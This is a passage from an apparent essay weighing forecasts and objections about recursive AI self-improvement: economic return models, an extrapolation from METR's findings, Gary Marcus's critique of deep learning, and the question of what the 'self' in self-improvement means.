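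A return of exactly 1, the value Cunningham and colleagues use, would only keep progress steady after full automation, and with a lower return progress would fade. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are very uncertain. They also say that gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't an independent finding. They want governments to require companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, which would supply some of the model's missing inputs.

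Zvi Mowshowitz expects less delay. In November he wrote that a "naive extrapolation" of METR's findings could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottlenecks. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, or laboratories could stop. His argument is stronger as a warning against assuming there is plenty of time than as a forecast. The forecast holds only if the next speed-up takes less time to arrive than the last, which a single measured doubling can't establish.

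The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that deep learning needs too much data, transfers poorly to unfamiliar situations, and should be combined with systems that manipulate explicit symbols. If those limits persist, models could keep optimising known methods without finding the new ones that further progress requires. Recent models' results on disguised planning problems and unfamiliar games weaken his claim about transfer, but they don't show that a model can invent a better way to learn.

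Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Every loop needs a signal of what counts as better, and someone or something has to supply that signal and revise it when it stops working. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. Copies of the same model share the same training, so their choices may converge, and adding more copies doesn't add variety. R-Zero's increasingly repetitive and faulty questions are a small example of this.

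The objection applies best to a model that works alone. A loop that runs through a whole company can accelerate even if no part of it is a "self". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a stricter standard, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. It says that the company has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. Research could keep accelerating for years at a laboratory that still depended on people, and it could slow down at a fully automated one as ideas became harder to find.
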